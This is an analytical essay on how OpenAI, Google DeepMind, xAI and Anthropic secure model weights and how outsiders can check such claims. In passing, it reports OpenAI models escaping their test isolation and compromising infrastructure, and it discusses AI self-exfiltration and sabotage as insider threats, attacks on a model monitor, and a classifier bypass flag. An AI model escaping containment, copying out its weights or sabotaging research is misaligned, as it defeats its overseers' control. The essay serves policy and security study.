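The entry on access is the clearest gain. In 2025 OpenAI had said only that it might require extra approvals, but it now listed approval by several people among the controls on its weights. OpenAI now claimed some version of two measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark, this one and the insider threat programme. Its list of assessments also included attack exercises, though it did not say who carries them out. These claims are a better basis for placing OpenAI above SL2 than anything Stein-Perlman had in 2025, but they do not establish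 SL3, because the names of the measures don't show how well they work.

The certificates have a similar limit. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and in a SOC 2 Type II audit an outside firm checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Both are evidence of an orderly security programme, but they don't test whether a determined gang could steal a particular file. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had also promised to summarise audit findings publicly from time to time. The 2026 document lists the audits but not their findings.

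### Astra and the Critical level

The Preparedness Framework has a Critical level above High, but OpenAI had not written a security standard for Critical models. It had promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI listed several stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision of the framework as future work.

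During Astra's development, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run until 28 August and continued smaller work under tighter controls. Continuing that work may have complied with the framework, which lets development continue once OpenAI has specified the controls and does not require it to publish them. The pauses are also some of the best evidence that OpenAI's security requirements constrain its work, since it said the changes had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

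Part of the pressure came from a failure of OpenAI's defences. OpenAI described in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* how its own models, running with reduced safeguards during hacking tests, escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI described a breakout by models rather than a theft of weights.

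The incident is nevertheless rare public evidence of how OpenAI's internal barriers performed. The High standard had required OpenAI to isolate workloads, divide its networks and give people and programs no more access than they needed. After the incident, OpenAI removed "potentially vulnerable shared services" and cut back standing privileges (access rights that stay switched on). These changes do not prove that OpenAI had fallen short of its standard, because defences can be in place and still fail. A model that starts inside a test environment is also quite different from a gang that has to break in, though a gang that got that far could have met some of the same barriers.

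OpenAI's new rules for its research systems are easier to test than its 2025 rules. OpenAI said it had designed its network controls so that taking over one workload is not enough for an attacker to reach the internet or other internal networks. A team of testers could check this by taking over a workload and trying to reach them. The rule is mainly meant to contain models, but it would also obstruct a thief trying to send weights out.

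OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra, however, again concentrated on the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model had reached Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI considered the risks of people misusing the model and of the model taking unauthorised actions. As evidence that its safeguards limit misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who stole the weights could train the model to stop refusing such requests.

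Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) said the company was protecting Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) with encryption and enhanced access controls. OpenAI had already said in May that it encrypted its weights in storage and in transit, and its August announcement did not explain what the "enhanced" protections added.

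## How were the claims of Google DeepMind and xAI judged?

In August 2025, Google DeepMind placed its security on RAND's scale, and xAI named the attackers it said it could stop. OpenAI had done neither, so critics now had more definite claims to judge. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman believed Google DeepMind's modest claim but not xAI's much stronger one.

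### How Google DeepMind matches security to danger

Google DeepMind (2025) added security levels to its Frontier Safety Framework in version 2.0, that February. In version 3.0, published in September, Google DeepMind gave these reasons for the level it recommends at each Critical Capability Level:

- Weapons (Level 2). A theft could be very damaging, because some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are hard to defend against. But the people whom the model would help most have low to medium resources, and are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.
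- Cyberattacks (Level 2). States might want such a model, but defenders can automate their work too and society can adapt.
- Manipulation (Level 2). The harm would come more slowly, and society has ways to resist it.
- Speeding up AI research (Level 3). A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones. However, Google DeepMind expected the speed-up to come from whole systems of models built into researchers' work, which makes one set of weights less valuable.
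- Fully automating AI research (Level 4). A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far more dangerous abilities.

In every case but the first, Google DeepMind also weighed how much security would hinder innovation. In its argument about weapons, it does not consider thieves who would pass the weights on to others.

### One sentence about Deep Think

Before releasing Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that works on several hypotheses in parallel, Google DeepMind had eight internal and seven external experts try to get its help with each stage of an attack. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the experts estimated that it helped substantially more than a web search with some stages. In separate tests, its answers did not consistently get a user past all the main obstacles.

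The company concluded that the model had reached an "alert threshold", an early warning set below the Critical Capability Level, and could not rule out that it had reached the level itself. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, the company took what it called a precautionary approach.

Google DeepMind addressed weight security in one sentence, writing that its security had "already been aligned with RAND SL2", the level its framework required. It did not list any measures or test results, or say who had made the assessment. It described its deployment safeguards at more length, including monitoring usage, closing abusive accounts and having its own testers try to defeat the protections. It also wrote an internal safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. But the safeguards it listed as the basis for that case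 all concern misuse through its own service.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework has the same imbalance. It promises a safety case for the deployment safeguards of any model that reaches a critical level. For security, it says only that Google's infrastructure undergoes penetration tests and other assessments, and that Google keeps improving the infrastructure in response.

"Aligned" is also a fairly vague word. Google DeepMind follows RAND's goals rather than its listed measures, so a missing measure would not show that the claim was false.

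Stein-Perlman noted that Google DeepMind had not justified the claim but still called it "totally credible", without explaining why. One reason to believe it is that Google has had to keep the opportunistic professional attackers that SL2 covers out of its email and cloud services for many years, so it would be surprising if it could not do the same for Gemini.

The low bar that made the claim believable was also Stein-Perlman's objection to it, since Stein-Perlman wanted SL3 for models of that time.

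### Google DeepMind takes back the concession

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think did not reach the critical level for weapons. If that is right, the framework never called for SL2 for Deep Think, and Stein-Perlman's objection is somewhat weaker.

The company did not describe this analysis, and it had rewritten the threshold in the meantime. In August, a model reached the level if it substantially increased a low-resourced attacker's ability to cause a mass casualty event. From September, a model had to help people with low to medium resources in ways that led to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The new definition covers better-resourced attackers, but it also depends on how much harm would follow, which is harder to show than technical knowledge.

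The newer Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on a set of biology laboratory questions, and its score on a virology test did not change significantly. Yet under the new framework it did not reach even the alert threshold for weapons, which Deep Think had reached under the old framework.

Google DeepMind's conclusion has reasonable support. Its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time by gathering public information, and outside testers found that the model gave people with less technical training minimal help and sometimes hindered them. A test of real-world harm is probably better than a test of technical knowledge. But the company changed its threshold and its assessment methods together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reassuring result came from better evidence and how much from the new threshold.

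The change also affected what Google DeepMind needed to say about security. The company found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no critical level of any kind, so the framework did not call for a particular security level. The company wrote a general paragraph that listed measures such as access management, physical security and rewards for people who report flaws, and said that it matches its security to the risk. The paragraph named no security level and was less specific than the company's earlier short sentence about Deep Think.

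### What the plus adds

In version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its recommendation for all three misuse thresholds to "Security Level 2+". Its examples of what this adds to SL2, against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, are:

- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- attack exercises that imitate well-resourced groups, including the stealthy and persistent kind that Anthropic excluded from ASL-3
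- active searches for intruders, with people ready to respond at any hour
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments for handling untrusted files and other inputs

The last two are less about theft. Google DeepMind had widened its aims to include stopping unauthorised changes to the weights, because someone who can alter a model may be able to remove its safeguards without taking a copy.

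The table shows where the new level fits. All the measures are examples, and the company expects them to change.

| Level | Example measures | Recommended for models that could |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Access management, authentication, physical security, secure storage, detection of suspicious activity | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation (until April 2026) |
| 2+ | Insider risk teams, background checks, advanced attack exercises, round-the-clock response | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation (since April 2026) |
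| 3 | Controls against one person getting access alone, hardened infrastructure, barriers to data leaving | Substantially speed up AI progress |
| 4 | Isolated weights, stronger data-centre security, fewer points to attack | Fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams |

Level 2+ is aimed at much the same attackers as RAND's SL3 but does not provide the same protection. Google DeepMind first lists controls against solo access and against data leaving at Level 3. These are close to the two-party approval and limits on outgoing data that Anthropic had highlighted in its ASL-3 announcement eleven months earlier. Under the 2+ examples, a dishonest researcher would have passed a background check and might attract the insider risk team's attention, but no listed control would physically stop that person from copying the weights. Google may well have such controls already, since it said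 that its security may often exceed the recommended level.

Some of what 2+ adds may also be existing practice. In version 3.1, the company gives background checks as an example of one such addition. But elsewhere in the document, it says its "baseline controls (such as background checks and access restrictions)" are enough to address the risk that its own staff will misuse a dangerous model.

Google DeepMind did not give a new argument for the higher level. Its changelog states the aim of protecting against insiders and non-state attackers, but the reasoning beside each threshold is almost unchanged from version 3.0. The company still argues that the people who would gain most from a weapons-capable model are unlikely to be highly skilled at stealing one. That was an argument for stopping at SL2 and does not explain why the company went further.

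*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI writing in a personal capacity, welcomed the stronger standard, especially on insiders. The reviewer was less impressed by the new governance section, in which Google DeepMind does not say who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

### Has Google reached Level 2+?

Google DeepMind did not claim to have reached the new level, 2+, either in version 3.1 or when it announced the change. It made the announcement in April 2026 by adding a short note to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the post that had introduced version 3.0. The note describes new "tracked" capability levels, which are meant to catch less extreme risks earlier, but does not mention 2+.

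The framework did not oblige Google DeepMind to make such a claim. It recommends Level 2+ for a model that reaches a critical level, but even then the company can accept the risk if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate, for instance because it matches the security of comparable models. Version 3.0 allowed the same alternative. The new version is slightly firmer because the company has removed the words "for example", which introduced its conditions for accepting risk in September.

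This makes the new level easy to adopt on paper. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google DeepMind's framework recommends Level 3 once AI progress has sped up substantially. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), the company found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although it was automating some parts of the work. By that finding, it had not yet reached the threshold for Level 3.

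Google's actual security could be better than its tiers suggest. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of how companies protect their internal models, put frontier developers as a group at a level "broadly equivalent" to SL3. If that holds for Google, the company was already above the level it recommends for misuse. But the estimate isn't specific to Google, and it is higher than that of the speaker in the FAR.AI talk, who thought most developers were only moving into SL3.

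### xAI's broader claim

xAI said in August 2025 that its security was sufficient to prevent "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its "critical model information". It did not define the second phrase, which presumably includes the weights and might also cover designs and training methods.

Taken literally, xAI's claim is stronger than Anthropic's, because xAI did not limit it to "most" attackers or exclude any non-state group or insider. Non-state actors include criminal syndicates, rival companies' spies and disgruntled xAI engineers, and a single successful theft by any of them would prove the claim false.

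| Developer | Whom it claimed to stop | Public support for the claim | Stein-Perlman's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Attackers covered by SL2 | None given | Credible, but too low |
| Anthropic | Most attackers, with some insiders, states and elite groups excluded | A report describing its main controls | Adequate if true, but the insider exclusion is dubious |
| xAI | Any motivated non-state actor | None given | Very implausible |

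The level of security xAI claimed would have met the standard that Stein-Perlman applied to Anthropic, but Stein-Perlman doubted that xAI had reached it. Such security was rare, and even Google did not claim to have it. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that xAI had not demonstrated anything about its own security, and that there was little reason to expect it to be better protected than its competitors.

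The comparison with Google is a little weaker than it looks. Google DeepMind claimed SL2 for Deep Think because its framework called for SL2, so its actual security may be stronger. The rest of the argument does not depend on Google. Security of this kind is expensive and slow to build, as Anthropic's account of its own unfinished work shows. A company that has built it can usually describe some of what it did without helping attackers, but xAI stated only its conclusion.

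The tests that xAI described that month could not show whether a gang could break into the servers where Grok's weights are stored. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) divides the risks into malicious use and loss of control, and explains that xAI's safety evaluations measure how the model behaves. Its example of loss of control is a rogue AI that exfiltrates its own weights, which would require a model that can manipulate people and hack systems. A test of Grok's behaviour may show whether Grok is likely to try this.

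### The exposed conversations

On the day xAI made its claim, a news report revealed that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. Stein-Perlman called the timing ironic and mentioned it after the other grounds, which deserve more weight.

Publishing users' conversations by mistake is a different failure from letting someone steal a model's weights. Conversations have to leave a company's systems so that users can read them, which means one faulty feature can expose a great many at once. Customers never need to receive the weights, so a company can keep them on separate machines, with separate controls and a separate team. It can therefore protect the weights well even if it is careless with its website.

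The accident does say something about xAI's habits. A company that checks carefully what it exposes to the internet is less likely to publish private conversations, and the same care helps it to find a server that it has left open or a forgotten copy of the weights. Some invented figures suggest how far this should move an outsider. Suppose that before the news, one thought there was a 10% chance that xAI was as secure as it said. Suppose also that a company with such good security has a 5% chance of an accident like this in a given period, and that other companies have a 10% chance. After the accident, the chance that xAI's claim is true becomes

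(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.005 ÷ 0.095, or about 5%.

The accident halves the estimate, but most of the doubt comes from the low starting estimate, which reflects the rarity of such security and xAI's failure to offer any evidence of it. Someone who started out 90% confident, perhaps after reading a convincing outside audit, would still be about 82% confident after the accident.

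Readers had no evidence to examine, so they had to decide how far to trust xAI's word. Its other safety claims from the same month are arguably more relevant to that decision than the exposed chats. xAI said that Grok 4 refused almost all harmful requests, even without the filters it had added for biological and chemical weapons. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the model did not refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent, but allowed that this might be intentional and that the safeguards might be narrow yet effective.

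## Was protection against non-state attackers enough for these models?

None of the four developers claimed in 2025 that it could keep out a state determined to steal its weights. Whether that was a serious gap depends on whether one fears that a theft would help an extremist with a biological weapon or give a rival or hostile government a model that speeds up AI research.

### Biological weapons

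Anthropic's weapons threshold concerns people with funding and up to a year to work, but no specialist knowledge at the start. In its activation report, Anthropic said that AI would mostly help such people with slow processes that require repeated exchanges with the model. They would therefore need reliable long-term access, through either a jailbreak that keeps working or a copy of the weights.

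Anthropic's view that a jailbreak is more likely than theft is plausible for extremists, because they can try out prompts at home but few could break into a well-defended company. If security only had to keep out most opportunistic attackers, as Karnofsky thought, ASL-3 was more than enough, and even the SL2 that Google DeepMind claimed might have been.

The main objection, made by Greenblatt and Stein-Perlman, is that extremists could get a model's weights without stealing them. If a gang stole the weights for money, or a state stole them for its own use, the weights could later reach extremists, even an amateur bioterrorist who could not have hacked Anthropic.

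Theft is also harder to undo than a jailbreak. When Anthropic discovers a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen its classifiers within days or weeks. It cannot recall a stolen model, and Greenblatt pointed out that the risk from a stolen model could grow as people find better ways to draw out its abilities. Anthropic allows for this in its testing policy, which includes a margin in case someone steals a model in the following months and improves it until it crosses a threshold. Theft could therefore be much rarer than jailbreaking and still account for a substantial part of the risk.

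The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists possible thieves of model weights, from amateur hackers to states, and notes that they would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to deploy models safely. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could redistribute an unguarded copy at scale. But the *International AI Safety Report* records no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so it evidently does not include the leaks that RAND counted at Meta and Mistral.

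It is less clear how many thieves would pass a model on. Banerjee argued in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief could not profit by offering a stolen model to the public, because the original developer could release its best model and serve it more cheaply at scale. That weakens one commercial motive, but a thief could still sell the model privately or demand a ransom. An extremist who obtained the model would need expensive hardware to run it, or someone willing to host it.

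Stein-Perlman concluded in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that SL3 suited the models of 2025, because criminals might steal the weights and let them spread. Ensuring safety would require SL5, since a state could steal the weights and then lose control of them. But a state has less reason than a gang to sell or publish a stolen model, so the main risk SL3 leaves open is that a state would store the weights carelessly. SL3 seems a reasonable compromise for this danger, and Anthropic's ASL-3 comes close to it if leaving insiders out of its scope does not give gangs an easy way in.

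The immediate stakes were also fairly modest. Stein-Perlman thought that biological risk would increase "somewhat" if extremists obtained the current models, and Greenblatt was not very worried about a short lapse in Opus 4's security. By February 2026, Anthropic had run a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, but Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still had neither compelling evidence that the risk was high nor a good enough case that it was low.

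### How long ASL-3 had to last

Greenblatt's stronger argument was about later models. A company that adopts a standard at one threshold must rely on it until a model reaches the next threshold. ASL-3 security therefore had to be good enough for every model between the two, including one just below the second.

Anthropic defines its upper threshold for weapons, CBRN-4, as the ability to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A model could fall just short of this threshold and still have only ASL-3 security, which is not meant to protect against states that target the company.

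For AI research, the range runs from AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research, to AI R&D-5, the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic measures progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms and better post-training added factors of 2.8 and 3:

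4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35-fold a year.

A model reaches AI R&D-5 if the world's leading models make, or look set to make, two years of that progress in one year. At 35-fold a year, two years of progress is 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000-fold.

That figure does not show directly how much faster the research itself would have to go. Suppose that computing power keeps growing 4.2-fold a year. Better methods must then supply a gain of 1,000 ÷ 4.2, or about 238-fold, in a year when they would normally supply 2.8 × 3 = 8.4-fold. Because these gains multiply, one compares their logarithms:

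log 238 ÷ log 8.4 ≈ 2.6.

Methods would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast as usual, close to Stein-Perlman's estimate of 2.5 times the normal rate of algorithmic progress. Greenblatt set a higher threshold, saying that roughly a fivefold acceleration of AI research would require Anthropic to move to ASL-4, and worried that the company might be late to notice it. Greenblatt did not show how to derive the fivefold figure, which may measure something slightly different.

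Greenblatt guessed that even a model just past AI R&D-4 would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and thought the forecast *AI 2027* implied it would be about twice as fast. On these estimates, Anthropic could comply with its policy while having a model that made AI research several times faster and that a foreign intelligence service could steal. Greenblatt thought AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security instead.

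*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes earlier wording in which Anthropic itself required ASL-3 for automated research but expected to need protection against states as well, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". When Anthropic split the threshold in two in March 2025, it kept protection against states only for the upper one.

In Anthropic's favour, it aimed to meet or nearly meet ASL-3 security, the lowest standard in the range, well before a model reached AI R&D-4. It planned to do so once a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It had no similar plan to meet ASL-4 early. Greenblatt also doubted that ASL-4 would stop a state making a serious effort, though Anthropic had not yet written that standard in any detail.

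### Theft or sabotage

At the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic worried more about sabotage by its own AI systems than about theft. It therefore required a separate written case describing the risks from models with goals of their own and how it had reduced those risks.

Sabotage is a serious danger, but theft matters too. Stein-Perlman argued that if thieves can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer cannot put much effort into safety without being overtaken. A developer with a secure lead can slow down and check its work.

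Much of the same security helps against both dangers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft of what protection against the most capable states would involve, is written mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research. It counts models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's systems as insider threats, and finds that the defences against them "substantially overlap" with those against states. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore in tension with its decision to exclude insiders who have access. An AI system working on the company's training code may need much the same access as a human researcher, and controls that would stop a dishonest researcher would often constrain the AI too.

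A better reason to doubt the value of weight security is that weights are only part of what a rival needs. Banerjee thought a thief would learn the model's architecture but few of the methods behind it, unless the developer had trained the model on internal documents that the thief could extract from it. RAND has extended its security levels to cover such know-how, which it considers far harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A company could secure its weights and still lose much of its lead when staff leave or talk. But this objection weakens as models improve, because a thief who steals a model capable of automated research can use it to work on the missing methods.

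### The cost of asking more of one company

Strict security slows research. Two examples came up in the comments on Greenblatt's post: a second, randomly chosen person might have to inspect all the code and commands a researcher runs on the weights, and offices and data centres might have no internet connection. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks isolated from the internet, and saw its limits on outgoing data as a step towards that.

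Protecting model weights also takes staff time away from other security work. Karnofsky thought the ASL-3 effort had usefully enlarged Anthropic's security capacity and that the limits on outgoing data were probably worthwhile. But he worried that the company had neglected less glamorous improvements that protect against many kinds of attack, and he was no longer sure that protecting weights should be the top priority.

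Protection against states would require far greater sacrifices. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it within about two years except by pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or restricting the company's products severely enough to have a similar effect. He expected some competitors to treat such a pause as an opportunity. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that it would fall behind less responsible developers and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but Stein-Perlman, who does not, also thought that a safety-focused company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less safe companies would be rushing ahead.

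An invented example shows how little one company can achieve. Suppose that three companies have equally capable models, and that thieves have a 20% chance of stealing each one's weights over some period, independently of the others. The chance that they steal at least one model is

1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 48.8%.

If one company cuts its own risk to 2%, the chance falls only to

1 − 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 37.3%.

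If all three do so, it falls to 5.9%. One company's effort benefits the world even less if thieves steal from its rivals instead, or if the secure company falls so far behind that nobody wants its model. The effort brings more benefit if that company has by far the best model, so the leading developer has the strongest reason to protect its weights.

This supports a common rule for all developers more than a low standard for each. When it announced *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said it had originally hoped governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to try to reach SL5 as fast as possible if they could. If that required too great a sacrifice, he wanted a company to have substantially better security than its rivals and prepare to prove it, say publicly that the race was making everyone's security worse, and try to agree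 on improvements with the others. Neither a common rule nor Stein-Perlman's proposals would require one company to stop alone.

### How faster progress changes the answer

Security takes years to build, so a company has to choose a security level for the models it will have when the work is finished. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development and massive investment. In February 2026 Karnofsky reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. By these estimates, a company that wanted SL5 ready by February 2028 should have started in February 2023, seven months before Anthropic published its first policy. Government help might shorten the five years, but in November 2026 Anthropic said it had already met its current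 threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.

Better models may also strengthen the attackers whom ASL-3 already covers. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee thought AI was very unlikely to give weak attackers enough help to steal weights from a leading developer unless it helped attackers far more than defenders. Banerjee was more worried about states. But theft by weak attackers seems less remote since OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure during tests in 2026. A company that promises to stop criminal gangs has to keep improving its defences to fulfil that promise.

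For biological weapons, the case for SL3 can hold for a while despite this, as long as models stay well short of CBRN-4 and the defences keep up with the gangs' abilities. The case is much weaker for automated research. A developer that begins work on state-proof security only when its models reach the upper threshold may spend years with a model that states badly want and can probably steal.

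## How can anyone outside a company check a security claim?

No outsider appears to have published a test of whether a thief could take a leading developer's model weights. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, most of it produced for other purposes, such as reassuring business customers or judging whether a model might deceive its developers.

### Certificates and reviews

Developers often cite SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certificates. A SOC 2 auditor examines controls in operation, but the company writes many of the commitments the auditor judges it against. Companies usually show the full SOC 2 report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, but some publish a shorter version called SOC 3.

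A SOC 3 report on HUMAN, a cybersecurity firm not involved in these disputes, has the usual limits. HUMAN designed its controls assuming that its customers and subcontractors would operate certain controls of their own. The description of its system "does not disclose the actual controls at the subservice organizations" (the subcontractors).

That exclusion matters because Anthropic keeps copies of Claude's weights on cloud companies' servers. If Anthropic's auditors use the same common method, a clean SOC 2 report would not show whether a host's staff could reach the machines, which is what Habryka asked. The cloud companies' own auditors check what those companies promised their customers in general, which may be much less than Anthropic promised the public.

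A private audit against the ASL-3 standard itself would be more useful, because the auditor could work from Anthropic's list of attackers. But version 2.2 of the RSP required Anthropic only to "develop plans" for audits.

The same version of Anthropic's policy also provided for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. The review did not cover whether the results were effective. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had compiled a Safeguards Report, that two executives had approved it and that the board had received it, without assessing whether a criminal gang could break into its systems. Anthropic does not appear to have published any such review, so outsiders have only the company's word even on whether it followed the procedures.

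Anthropic has since moved much of its public reasoning into Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of these reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report and thought it should next time.

### Attack exercises

Outsiders want to know whether people who try to reach a model's weights can do so, and a penetration test comes closest to measuring this. A hired team that copies the weights provides strong evidence against the company's claim, but a failed attempt gives the company weaker evidence of security than one might expect.

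Suppose that a team of a given skill has a probability *p* of succeeding in any one exercise, and that the exercises are independent. The chance that *n* exercises all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one rejects any value of *p* that would make such a run of failures less than 5% likely, the highest value that remains is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the attackers fail in all five exercises, this comes to about 45%, and if they fail in all twenty, about 14%. A company that has stopped five attacks in a row could still be facing a team that would get in almost half the time.

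The calculation also treats hired testers and real thieves as equivalent. Testers usually have a few weeks and a contract that forbids bribery and threats, while a criminal gang can wait a year for an opening. But companies often give testers a head start, such as a working employee login, and a failed attack from that position is stronger evidence of security. To interpret a result, an outsider therefore needs to know who attacked, for how long, from what starting point, and what was off limits. None of the four developers published those details with its 2025 claims.

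Outsiders can test a company's internal defences. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report of the same name, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own models. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. A similar exercise against the controls that protect model weights would be more sensitive, but Anthropic has already accepted the principle of outside testing.

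### What employees can report

Employees see a company's defences far more often than a visiting auditor does. Anthropic publishes its policy on reporting noncompliance alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but under version 2.2 of the RSP, anonymous reports went to one of the two people who had decided that the company met the security standard. Outsiders hear about a report only if the company discloses it or an employee goes public.

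Public statements by employees help, but they can be hard to interpret. Clinton and Karnofsky were both well placed to answer Habryka, but a reader could easily have drawn opposite conclusions from their first replies. A careful company also limits who knows how its defences work, so an honest employee may be vouching for defences they have never seen.

Silence from staff is also some evidence that a security claim is true. If hundreds of engineers could obviously take the model weights, one of them would probably have complained by now. But silence is weak evidence against faults that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic had one for most of a year.

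### Eleven months without the classifiers

In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its main ASL-3 protections had been missing from a large part of its operations since the month it activated the standard. The protection belonged to the deployment half of ASL-3, so the case involves no theft of weights, but it is still the best public evidence of how far a developer can be mistaken about its own safeguards.

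In its May 2025 activation report, Anthropic described the classifiers that block help with biological weapons as central to its deployment protections and "consistent across environments". Anthropic could exempt some customers, but it would first verify that the organisation was legitimate and reasonably secure, and would then monitor how it used the exemption.

Anthropic also pays outside vendors whose workers talk to its models and judge the answers, which helps to train and test them. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not block anything on the platforms these workers used. The figures in the Risk Report are large, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, set out:

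- About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.
- The vendors vetted these people, and many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers whom Anthropic worries about.
- The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rating a fixed set of answers.
- Anthropic conceded in a footnote that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. A job in red-teaming, which here means trying to provoke harmful answers, would have been enough.

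The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording suspicious conversations or sending them to reviewers, so the reviewers had nothing from these platforms to examine.

Neither thezvi nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains how Anthropic noticed the flag. In the same month, Anthropic dealt with a separate breach involving contractors at data-labelling vendors. That investigation may have led it to the flag, but this is a guess. The public learned of the gap about four months after it closed.

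Anthropic's main reason for thinking that little harm resulted is the one behind its 2025 focus on lasting jailbreaks, that a novice would need a model's help repeatedly. It offers limited comfort here, because the average contractor had

133,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 2,660 exchanges,

which is plenty for a long project. Many contractors will have had far fewer, but others must have had more.

The transcripts had survived, and they provide better reassurance. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent during the period and look for dangerous biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the other 62. This is a fairly strong check, though Claude might also have missed someone who disguised their questions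 well enough.

Anthropic then said that its February 2026 rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons should have been "low", not "very low". According to thezvi, Anthropic worried less about what the contractors had done than about the chance that it had made similar mistakes elsewhere, and thezvi thought this was exactly the right concern.

Similar mistakes could affect the security of model weights. There is no sign that Anthropic knew about the gap when it described its protections in 2025 or rated the risk in February. An outsider who had asked only whether the company was honest would have correctly concluded that it was, but would still have misjudged its safeguards.

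Outside testing did not reveal the gap either, because it only measured how well the classifiers worked where they were running. Anthropic ran a bounty programme for people who could defeat its classifiers, and the UK AI Security Institute searched for jailbreaks with considerable success. Testers could likewise find that nobody gets past Anthropic's two-party approval, yet miss a forgotten copy of the weights that the approval system doesn't cover. The flag was a bypass, and Anthropic had said in May 2025 that its next step on security was to reduce "exceptions and bypasses".

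Anthropic had also argued its case for the deployment measures at much greater length than its case for security, and many more outsiders could test them. If a gap of this size could last eleven months in those measures, a smaller one in the defences around the weights could plausibly last longer. The comparison is limited because far fewer people and systems handle weights than handle conversations, and Anthropic may check them more closely. But the theft of a file leaves no transcripts to review, and Anthropic might never learn of it if the fault that let the thief in had also stopped the logging.

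Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing its mistakes. thezvi, who was at first sceptical of Risk Reports, expected mistakes at least this bad but did not expect the company to reveal them.

### Incidents closer to the weights

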